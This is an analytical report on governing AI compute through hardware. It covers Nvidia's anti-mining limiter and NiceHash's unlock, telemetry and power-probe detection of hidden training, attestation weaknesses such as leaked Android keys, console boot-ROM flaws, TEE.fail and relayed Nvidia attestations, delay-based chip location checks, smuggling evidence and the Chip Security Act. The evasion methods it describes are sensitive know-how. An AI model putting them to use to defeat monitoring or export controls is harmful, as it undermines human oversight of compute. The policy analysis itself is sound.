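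An owner could edit the driver to remove a check that ran only there, so Nvidia tied the check to the rest of the card. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* describes a "secure handshake" between the driver, the processor and the card's firmware. According to HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction*, the firmware accepted only drivers with the right cryptographic signature. Making that signature requires Nvidia's secret key, so the card would reject an edited driver.

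Owners could still have avoided the limit by going back to an older driver without it, if one had existed. Nvidia prevented this by starting with a new product, whose drivers had all included the limit so far.

### Three versions of the limit, and how long they held

The first version of the limit worked for less than three weeks. In March 2021 Nvidia gave developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked part of the limiting code. Legit Reviews found that an RTX 3060 with this driver mined at over 50 MH/s, about twice the limited speed. Nvidia said it had included internal development code by mistake, and withdrew the driver.

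Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains why Nvidia withdrew the driver too late. The cards accepted the driver because it had a genuine Nvidia signature. It had no expiry date, and people could keep sharing copies indefinitely. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of Nvidia's other checks still worked.

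Nvidia could not repair the cards it had already sold, so it revised the limiter for new ones. RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May 2021 needed a newer driver, and HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief* reports that Gigabyte listed its new cards as "Revision 2.0". Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* then announced that Nvidia was extending the limit to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, whose boxes would be labelled "Lite Hash Rate". Cards of those models that people had already bought kept their full mining speed.

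This second version failed gradually. NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, recovered 70% of full mining speed in August 2021, and Wccftech reports that later releases reached 80%. On 7 May 2022, NiceHash announced full speed on nearly all limited cards. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) says independent testing confirmed the claim.

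The table applies these percentages to the cards' full speeds.

| Date | Change | Share of full speed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limit | 50% | RTX 3060: 25 MH/s |
| Mid-March 2021 | Nvidia releases a driver without the full limit | 100% | RTX 3060: 50 MH/s |
| Late May 2021 | New RTX 3080s ship with the revised limit | 50% | RTX 3080: 49 MH/s |
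| August 2021 | NiceHash recovers part of the speed | 70% | RTX 3080: 69 MH/s |
| Later releases | NiceHash recovers more | 80% | RTX 3080: 78 MH/s |
| 7 May 2022 | NiceHash recovers all of it | 100% | RTX 3080: 98 MH/s |

The second version of the limit thus worked fully for two to three months and partly for about eleven. Someone who bought an RTX 3080 with this limit in late May 2021 and installed each NiceHash release would have lost roughly 25% to 35% of the card's mining output over those eleven months.

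Nvidia had meanwhile put a third version of the limit on two cards released in January 2022, the RTX 3050 and a 12 GB model of the RTX 3080. About four months later, on 19 May, NiceHash raised mining on those cards from about 50% of full speed to 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

In late February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen more than a terabyte of Nvidia's data, including source code for drivers and firmware. The group asked Nvidia to remove the mining limit instead of making the usual demand for money, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022). According to Sims's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*, the group also claimed to be selling a bypass and threatened to publish the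 limiter's algorithm unless Nvidia issued firmware without the limiter.

It is unclear whether the theft helped anyone defeat the limit. Source code shows how a check works, but signing a new driver requires Nvidia's key. NiceHash had already recovered 70% of full speed six months before the theft, and it announced a full unlock about ten weeks after. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* says NiceHash did not reveal exactly how the unlock worked.

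It is also uncertain whether the limit kept many cards out of miners' hands. NiceHash said it "did not discourage miners at all", according to DigitalMoneyBox's *Nvidia’s Lite Hash Rate Tech to Stop Crypto Miners ‘Was Pointless’*, but the company had an interest in saying so. A better reason for doubt is that many owners found the RTX 3060 made a profit even with the limit on, according to AleksandarK's *NVIDIA to Introduce a New GeForce RTX 3060 GPU SKU*. The shortage eased for other reasons. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) notes that card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, months before the full unlock. Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

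### What carries over to AI

A signature proves who made a driver, but not that the driver contains the limit. Nvidia's faulty release passed every check on the card because Nvidia had made it. A government that relied on signed software to restrict AI would face the same risk with every version the manufacturer signed, including test versions. One mistaken release would be enough to let the owners of all compatible cards remove the restriction at no cost.

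The risk is greatest for cards whose hardware could run faster than their software allows. A driver release is unlikely to restore the RTX 4090D's missing processing blocks, but the limit on the RTX 5090D's AI speed may be easier to undo. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* reports that the card otherwise has the full specifications of the standard RTX 5090. A later Tom's Hardware article, *RTX 5090D overclocked to 3.4 GHz consumes 1,000W*, places the limit in the driver. If that is right, a faulty release could give the card the standard RTX 5090's AI speed, which is well above the US export threshold.

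Miners also stood to make money by defeating the limiter. Smith estimates that an RTX 3060 without the limit earned about $5 a day in profit, enough to cover its $329 list price in 66 days. Halving its output would cost the owner about $2.50 a day, or more than $900,000 a year for 1,000 cards. Individual miners did not need the skill to defeat the limiter, because NiceHash could do it once and offer the result to all of them. NiceHash had a commercial reason to do so, because miners who wanted the extra speed had to use its software.

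The same economics would apply to AI. A company short of data-centre chips might value the lost speed more than a miner would, and one successful bypass could again spread as ordinary software. As in mining, a single unlocked card would be useful, in this case for running a small model, though not for a large training run.

### Recognising AI work on a card

Ethereum mining was easy to detect. Every miner had to run the same calculation, because the network rejected the results of any other, so Nvidia could look for one fixed pattern. The limiter did not cover other coins. Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, notes that some early reports of a broken limiter came from people mining a different currency.

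AI developers have more freedom than miners because they can change a model's design or number format and still get a useful model. Their work also resembles other uses of the card. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found over 90% of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Scientific computing also relies heavily on matrices, and games use the card's matrix-multiplying circuits for DLSS, Nvidia's AI method for upscaling images. Digital Trends pointed out before the 5090D's release that slowing these circuits would make the card worse for gamers.

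A forum user in China claimed that the 5090D recognises AI and mining work and locks itself after three seconds. The claim is doubtful. In Tom's Hardware's account, the lock affects AI inference (running a trained model) but apparently not generative AI, which is a form of inference. The user also said that owners could not overclock the card, but an Asus executive later did so after modifying the board. A fixed cut in AI speed is enough to explain the published specifications without the card having to recognise anything.

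AI training can in principle be recognized by its distinctive pattern of computation. A training step runs data forward through the model, works backward to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and then updates the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, while inference needs only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a card's ordinary readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, reveal this difference. They took nine readings a second during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models, including the RTX 5080 and 5090. Their program distinguished training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy. On kinds of disguised training it had not encountered before, its accuracy averaged about 92% and fell to 43% in the hardest case.

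Even with the 98.2% figure, false alarms would be a problem on consumer cards, because so few of them train AI models. The program wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. If 1,000 out of a million cards were training models, one check of every card would catch about 990 of them and raise some 30,000 false alarms, so 97% of the alarms would be wrong. An inspector could follow up an alarm at a data centre, but an automatic limiter would slow the card of someone rendering a film. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more training. The program also transferred poorly between consumer cards and data-centre chips, so a regulator would need examples from each new type of card.

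The owner can also falsify the readings. Monfared and colleagues write that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then tested four ways of disguising training. An improved detector caught at least 99% of cases for three of them. For the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, and adding a rule raised this to at least 98%.

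The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. Even when detection fails to catch evaders, it can therefore slow them about as much as Nvidia's limiter slowed miners. However, someone has to install the probe and protect it from tampering, which is feasible in a data centre but not in a million homes.

Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much work a chip has done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on the number format. In the worst case, a check of total energy use could miss hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in its declared format over the same period. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. Extra checks, such as rerunning the declared work, reduced it to about 6% at best. Circuits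 that count operations inside the chip would remove the need to estimate work from power, but they would require new hardware.

### Revising a limit after it fails

Nvidia could not withdraw its faulty driver from owners' computers, but a limit that depended on a remote authority could be revised. For example, a card might need new approval every 30 days to run AI work at full speed, and the authority would approve only certain driver versions. After a mistake like the one in March 2021, the authority could stop approving the faulty version, and cards still using it would slow down within a month. The authority could also update the detection rules as AI methods changed and require owners to install the new rules before the next approval.

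This arrangement would have drawbacks that Nvidia's limiter did not. Owners would have to connect their cards regularly, and a failure of the authority's servers could slow legitimate work everywhere. Anyone who wanted to approve a faulty driver or disable other people's cards would also have a reason to attack the authority. Most importantly, the card would still have to enforce the deadline, so an owner who could alter that part of the card would not need approval.

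Like Nvidia's revised limit in May 2021, a remote check would at first cover only new cards. The RTX 4090s and 5090s already in people's homes could keep running their current drivers.

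## Phones, consoles and secure servers: attestation when the owner is the adversary

An authority that renews a card's permission every month would depend on attestation to identify the card and the software it runs. Phone makers have used attestation for about a decade, and console makers use the same kind of checked start-up code to keep out pirated games. Phones and consoles are a useful guide to how attestation would work on gaming cards, because owners keep these devices at home and some want to get past the checks.

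### How attestation works

Attestation has five steps:

1. In the factory, the maker puts a secret key in the chip's root of trust. The maker also signs a certificate for the matching public key, which other people can use to check the chip's signatures but not to make them.
2. When the device starts, it first runs code that the maker fixed permanently in the chip. That code checks the next piece of software before running it, the next piece checks the one after, and so on. The chip records a fingerprint of each piece, a short number that changes if the software changes.
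3. A server sends the device a new random number, called a challenge.
4. The device signs the challenge and the fingerprints with its secret key and sends them back.
5. The server checks the signature, traces the certificate back to the maker's root certificate, and looks for the key on a list of revoked keys. It then compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.

The fresh challenge stops an owner from recording a good reply and resending it later. Nvidia takes the same precaution when checking whether a certificate has been revoked. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, its tools classify certificates as valid, expired, invalid or revoked, and check that the revocation answer is not a copy of an old one.

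A successful check proves that someone with access to a valid key signed the challenge moments ago. If the key has never left the chip, it also proves that the device is genuine and started with the listed software. It does not prove who owns the device, what it has computed or where it is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes the point about location for Nvidia's system.

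Even the software check may cover less than its name suggests. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports passing attestation with a modified driver module. The fingerprint probably covers the driver code that runs on the chip but not the part that runs on the host computer. *PAL*M* (2026) extends attestation to properties of AI models, using an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. Its design trusts both chips and excludes physical attacks, such as swapping the graphics chip, so signing more claims doesn't help if an owner can get at the key.

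Attestation also gives no information about devices that never reply. Suppose a country registered a million RTX 5090s and 95% of them replied each month. On the earlier estimate of 2 × 10^21 FLOP per card, the other 50,000 could together do 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is California's threshold. Most of the cards that didn't reply would probably be broken or switched off, but the authority couldn't tell which ones.

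### Leaked keys on Android phones

Android is the largest test of attestation on devices that consumers own. Banks and game companies use attestation to block jailbroken phones. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that Android has supported attestation since version 7.0, and that makers of phones with version 8.0 or later must install a Google-provided key in the factory.

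These are batch keys, which many phones share. Android's compatibility rules suggest sharing each key among about 100,000 phones, so that apps can't use it to track one person. But a single leak affects the whole batch. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* reports that some manufacturers failed to protect the files that contain the keys. Anyone with a copy of such a file can produce statements that look authentic without breaking into a phone's chip, so a jailbroken phone can pass as an unmodified one.

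Google responds by revoking leaked keys. Its Android Developers guide, *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, tells companies to check every key in the certificate chain against Google's revocation list. A company that doesn't will go on accepting copies of the leaked keys. Revoking a batch key can penalise up to 100,000 honest owners, so Google has a reason to be sure a key has leaked before revoking it.

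Companies can also make mistakes when checking attestations. Conference Intel's *Breaking Chains* (2025) summarises a security conference talk about flaws in a library that Google supplied for this task. The flaws let a key in ordinary memory pass as one protected by hardware. After one service fixed its library, the share of its traffic that came from bots reportedly fell from 30% to 2%. These figures come from a third-party summary, so they are less reliable than a published measurement.

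Google has since introduced Remote Key Provisioning, under which a phone creates its own keys and obtains short-lived certificates from Google over the internet. Manufacturers therefore no longer have to handle shared secret keys. Android Police describes this as a longer but more secure chain of trust. Google also introduced a new root certificate in February 2026, and according to Bayton, phones with remote provisioning have used only that root since 10 April 2026. A server that had not added the new root by then would have started rejecting legitimate phones. An authority for graphics cards would have to manage similar changes without cutting off people who had done nothing wrong.

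Older phones still have factory keys, and leaks continue. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) reported in August that leaked keys were in circulation and still passed Google's checks. Licel says it detects misused keys two months earlier on average. It sells this detection, so it has an interest in making the gap look large. The basic problem is still plausible, because Google can revoke a key only after learning of the leak.

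A delay of two months would not by itself defeat a control on large training runs. In two months, 5,000 RTX 5090s do about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the EU threshold. If cards stopped working at full speed when their key was revoked, the developer would need about six leaked keys in succession to reach the threshold, which a steady supply of leaks would provide.

Compute accounting would work better if each card had its own key. A server could then detect when one key was used for several cards, and revoking that key would affect only one honest owner. However, individual keys would also let the authority track each card over time, which Google designed batch keys to prevent.

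### Two consoles with flaws in their permanent code

Consoles show how well start-up checks work when owners attack the device. The maker fixes the first code that runs permanently in the chip so that an owner can't replace it. The maker can't replace it either, so any flaw in that code lasts as long as the console.

The first Nintendo Switch, released in March 2017, uses Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip. In April 2018 the security researcher Kate Temkin and the group ReSwitched published a flaw in the chip's start-up code that let anyone with physical access to the console run their own software before Nintendo's later checks could take effect. An owner needed only a USB connection and very cheap equipment. Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million consoles by then and could not repair them with an update. It began selling consoles with corrected chips later in 2018.

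Nintendo could still ban individual consoles from online play when it caught them running pirated games, because each console has its own certificate. Owners who stayed offline avoided the ban. Owners of graphics cards could avoid a similar ban the same way, because a card needs no outside service to train or run a model.

Microsoft's Xbox One, released in November 2013, lasted much longer. Pure Xbox (2026) reports that nobody properly hacked the console for over 12 years. The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the attack at a conference in 2026, and TechSpot calls it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) notes that this attack also targets permanent start-up code, so Microsoft can't fix it with an update.

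The attack is much harder to repeat than the one on the Switch, and most owners could not do it at home. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the effort behind it at about 100,000 to several million restarts. According to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, it requires modifying the circuit board and adding electronics, and it works only on the original model, not the later One S and One X.

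Motive may explain some of the difference. Since 2016 Microsoft has let Xbox One owners run their own programs in a developer mode, so hobbyists had less need to break the console's security. A company short of AI chips would have more money and a stronger reason to try than hobbyists did. Even so, the Xbox One is evidence that a maker can protect a mass-market device from its owner for longer than most graphics cards remain useful.

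For a regulator, how hard a break is to repeat matters more than how hard it was to achieve the first time. Altering another early Switch takes almost no effort, while altering another Xbox One takes skilled work on that console. A leaked Android key is even easier to reuse than the Switch flaw, because people can copy it like any other file.

### Physical attacks on protected servers

Server processors from Intel and AMD have protected modes called trusted execution environments (Intel's SGX and TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP). The processor encrypts a program's memory with keys that the operating system never has, so a cloud company can't read its customers' data. It also signs attestations, which let customers check that the protection is on. Many proposals for verifying AI training remotely build on these modes.

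Researchers published three physical attacks on secure servers in 2025. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, describes two of them: WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and Birmingham. The third, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), extended WireTap to newer servers. The table also draws on replies from Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

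| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | What failed | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access to the server | $50 to $1,000 | Secrecy and attestation on Intel servers with older memory | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Physical access to the server | $50 to $1,000 | Secrecy and attestation on Intel servers with older memory | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of Intel's attestation keys and of signing keys in AMD's protected mode | Intel: out of scope; AMD: no fix planned |

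"Out of scope" means the makers never promised to protect against someone who can physically tamper with the server. That limit is reasonable for a cloud service, whose customers can choose a provider they trust to guard the building, but unsuitable for a control on hardware that the owner may want to misuse.

Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts that a hobbyist could buy, whereas earlier work had put the price of the necessary equipment at around $170,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) repeats a claim that the attack takes three minutes, which probably excludes preparation. The Intel servers had passed as fully up to date, and with a key from one of them, the researchers could sign false attestations on any processor.

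The underlying weakness is in the encryption hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way, which gives an observer information about the contents. Intel's earlier protection for home computers varied the encryption with every write but covered only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel dropped this variation to protect up to a terabyte on servers. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with an update, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable.

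*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a later attack that used only software to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. AMD derives a different attestation key from this secret for each firmware version, so that an outdated processor can't pass as an updated one. Anyone with the secret can derive the key for any version and claim to run the latest one.

### How the attacks affect Nvidia's attestation

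Nvidia's protected mode depends on the server processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a customer checks one signed report from the processor and another from the Nvidia chip. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the protected program on the processor has the privileges needed to configure the Nvidia chip. If the processor's report is false, a genuine report from the Nvidia chip is much less informative.

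Chuang and colleagues passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own to two applications, which accepted it while the work ran with no protection. An owner could in principle deceive a regulator in the same way, by presenting an attestation from an approved chip while doing the computing on a different machine.

They did not report extracting a secret key from an Nvidia chip, so an evader using their approach would still need a genuine chip to sign each reply. Nvidia's reports also identify the chip that signed them, so an authority with a complete register could notice one chip signing reports for many machines. The attack is therefore more serious for a regulator that wants to know what a chip is doing than for one that only wants to count them.

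Chuang and colleagues report that some companies that rely on these protected modes now verify that a processor is in a secure cloud data centre, or accept only specific processors from an approved list. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, because an attacker has to install equipment on the machine. These measures help only when the data centre's operator is trustworthy, so they don't stop an operator who is evading the rule, and they are no use for a card in a private home.

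### What consumer cards can attest

Nvidia lists no GeForce gaming card among the products that support its protected mode. The table combines Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* with the Nvidia forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* and an October 2026 list by Super Protocol (2026), a company that sells services based on protected modes.

| Product | Use | Protected mode with attestation |
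|---|---|---|
| H100, H200, B200 | Data centres | Yes |
| RTX Pro 6000 Server Edition | Servers | Yes |
| RTX Pro 6000 workstation editions | Professional desktops | Expected |
| DGX Spark | Small desktop AI computer | No |
| GeForce RTX 4090, RTX 5090 | Gaming | Not listed |

Nvidia also offers attestation outside the protected mode, but apparently not for gaming cards. In its fleet-monitoring software, this function works only on chips of the Blackwell generation or later, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*. The RTX 5090 is a Blackwell card, but the software also requires Nvidia's data-centre driver, and Nvidia describes the service as one for data-centre chips.

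Gaming cards have some of the parts that attestation needs, including the signature check behind the mining limiter and the permanent identifier in the processor. The signature check keeps altered drivers off the card but doesn't prove to anyone else what is running. The identifier is weak evidence by itself because the owner can falsify what the computer reports. An authority would need the card to sign both the identifier and the software fingerprints with a protected key.

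Nvidia could probably add attestation to future gaming cards. In November 2024 a reply in the forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* described attestation as "effectively just Hopper", the H100's generation. Nvidia has since extended it to Blackwell, including the RTX Pro 6000 Server Edition, which has the same processor design as the RTX 5090, so the gaming card may already contain the circuits. It is unclear whether Nvidia also gives each gaming card a certified key in the factory. If it doesn't, Nvidia would struggle to add trustworthy attestation after the sale, because it would have to install the key on a machine that the owner controls.

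The RTX 4090 is a less promising candidate. According to the forum reply, attestation was limited to the H100's generation, and the 4090, which was already on sale at the time, belongs to a different one.

### Making evasion expensive and visible

Supporters of hardware controls can reply that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. Ansari argues that, for companies and other private groups, it needs to make evasion cost more than compliance. For governments, which can afford specialised laboratories, it should make tampering leave evidence that inspectors can find. Nuclear inspection similarly aims to detect cheating. Ansari adds that even a government could not plausibly open and edit thousands of chips one at a time.

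That argument is convincing for attacks like the one on the Xbox One, where compromising each device takes skilled work. It is weaker when an attacker can copy a key, because one successful attack may then be enough for many machines. Ansari also expects ordinary companies to attack mainly software, and better-funded groups to use physical attacks selectively. Some physical attacks need equipment that costs less than $1,000, which almost any company could afford.

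A separate key for each card would force an evader to repeat the attack, but repeating it may still be cheap. The 5,000 RTX 5090s in the earlier example cost about $10 million. If a future version of the card supported attestation and a technician earning $60 an hour could extract its key in an hour, the labour for 5,000 cards would cost $300,000, or 3% of their price. If each card took eight hours, the labour would cost $2.4 million, or 24%, and occupy 20 people for a year. The lower cost probably would not deter a company, but the higher one might, partly because any of those 20 people could report the company.

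Evasion with a stolen key is also hard to detect remotely. Inspectors could look for physical damage, but an attack that needs only temporary equipment may leave few traces. The chance of finding altered cards depends on where they are. If 5% of the cards in a data centre showed signs of tampering, inspecting 60 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 5,000 altered cards were scattered among a million homes, inspectors would need to visit about 600 homes for the same chance, and finding one card would not lead them to the others.

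## Checking where a chip is: the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Attestation identifies the chip that signed a message but doesn't show where the chip was at the time. To check location, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. The delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Congress is close to requiring some form of location check for AI chips sold abroad, and Nvidia already offers one to data centres.

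### Measuring distance by delay

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. The signal has to go out and back, so the greatest possible distance between the server and the chip is:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time / 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The server times the exchange with its own clock, so changing the chip's clock doesn't help an evader. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a regulator who suspected a radio link would use a limit of 1,500 km instead.

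One reply places the chip inside a circle around the server, and replies to other servers narrow the area to where the circles overlap. Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds and one in Bangkok within 13. The chip must be within 400 km of Singapore and 1,300 km of Bangkok. The second limit rules out Singapore, which is about 1,430 km from Bangkok, and the remaining area is mostly Malaysia and the sea around it.

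Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables don't run straight and network equipment takes time to forward each message. An owner can add delay but can't remove the travel time. Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that added delay only widens the area where the chip could be, and that an area that is suspiciously large or extends into a restricted country is a reason to investigate.

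Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute because, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the median accuracy of delay-based checks at about 60 miles (100 km) and concludes that they identify the right country almost every time. That is plausible for a chip in Singapore, because the Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away and a reply from Hainan to a server in Singapore would take at least 20 milliseconds. It is less convincing for Hanoi, which is about 150 km from the Chinese border. A chip that replied to a server in Hanoi within 5 milliseconds could be in the Chinese city of Nanning.

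The 60-mile figure also describes a best guess, which is easier to manipulate than the strict limit. An owner might shift the guess by delaying some replies more than others, but the overlapping circles would still contain the chip's real location. With slow connections, however, the strict limit produces an area too large to clear an honest owner. *AI compute governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a trial of the method, identified frequent false positives as a potential problem.

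Both methods locate whatever holds the signing key. If an owner extracted the key, a computer in Malaysia could respond to location checks in place of a chip running in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

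Location checks can't find chips that are in storage, switched off or disconnected from the internet, and smugglers often divert chips before anyone installs them. Transformer describes the usual pattern, in which a shell company in a third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A regulator might notice that 1,000 chips sold to a company in Malaysia had never responded to a check, and could send an inspector to the address. An empty building there would be evidence of diversion but would not show where the chips had gone.

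### The evidence of smuggling

Demand for location checks grew with the evidence that large numbers of chips were reaching China. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total AI compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025 alone. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one measures computing speed and the other counts chips, but they suggest a similar scale.

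Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The two countries may count some goods differently, so this large gap isn't proof of smuggling.

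Individual shipments are much harder to trace. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the non-profit C4ADS, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes: purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and companies with opaque ownership. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the study found $13.4 million of chips on the Southeast Asian route between 2022 and 2025, less than 1% of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chip, so the true total could be far higher.

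Some of those shipments contained AD102 processors. Nvidia uses these in both the RTX 4090 and professional cards, so the records don't show how many were gaming products.

The criminal cases involve larger sums. TRT World mentions smuggling rings charged with trying to send more than $160 million of Nvidia processors to China. Dorsey cites a $2.5 billion smuggling case. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the indictment gave the location bill new urgency.

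The most politically important case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that C4ADS links to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a former Megaspeed executive helped send at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed and says Nvidia counted every chip Megaspeed deployed. If Nvidia had to count them on site, the dispute also supports the case for remote checks.

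### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for exploring location verification.

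The bill has since become more flexible. A July 2025 revision, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and let companies use audits or certifications instead of signals from the chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and industry feedback.

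Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that Senate leaders were including the act and two other bills on chip exports and chipmaking equipment in a package of amendments. By November the Senate's defence bill contained all three. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

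In early December, House and Senate leaders agreed to put the three bills in the final defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, and that the bills had changed little in the negotiations. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the package, so the Act was not yet in force, though it was likely to become law.

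The most detailed recent wording is in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, dated 28 June. It would require exporters to secure each covered product with a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted the product to a restricted country. Exporters could use any of several mechanisms, subject to the Commerce Department's rules:

- inspectors could visit the customer's site and count the chips;
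- a trusted company, such as one with its headquarters in the US, could certify that all the chips are accounted for, provided it keeps continuous control of them;
- a trusted server could check the chips' location by delay, using only software or firmware;
- the department could accept another method that gives significant confidence.

The Act would therefore not require every exported chip to respond to location checks. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it might require delay checks in Malaysia but accept a certificate from a large US cloud company in Germany. It could also keep a record of each product's location and current user.

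If the president signed the Act at the end of December 2026, the department would have to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms by late July 2027, draft rules by late September and finalize them by the end of the year. The rules could require companies, after a reasonable time for repairs, to report chips whose location they could not confirm. The department could demand stronger mechanisms later, and it could waive the requirements if they put US companies at an undue disadvantage.

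### Whether the Act covers gaming cards

The Act's June wording does not cover gaming cards. It covers listed export categories, including 3A090, the main one for fast AI chips, but excludes products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". The Commerce Department would have to keep adjusting the definition so that it covered only data-centre products. Eastland reported minimal changes, which suggests that the exclusion is still in the final package.

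Earlier versions of the bill were less clear about consumer cards. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original as covering chips classified under 3A090 and a related category for computers, which might have included cards above the export threshold, such as the RTX 4090 and 5090. The July 2025 draft let the department narrow the scope to chips marketed for AI data centres, and the June 2026 text made the narrower scope mandatory.

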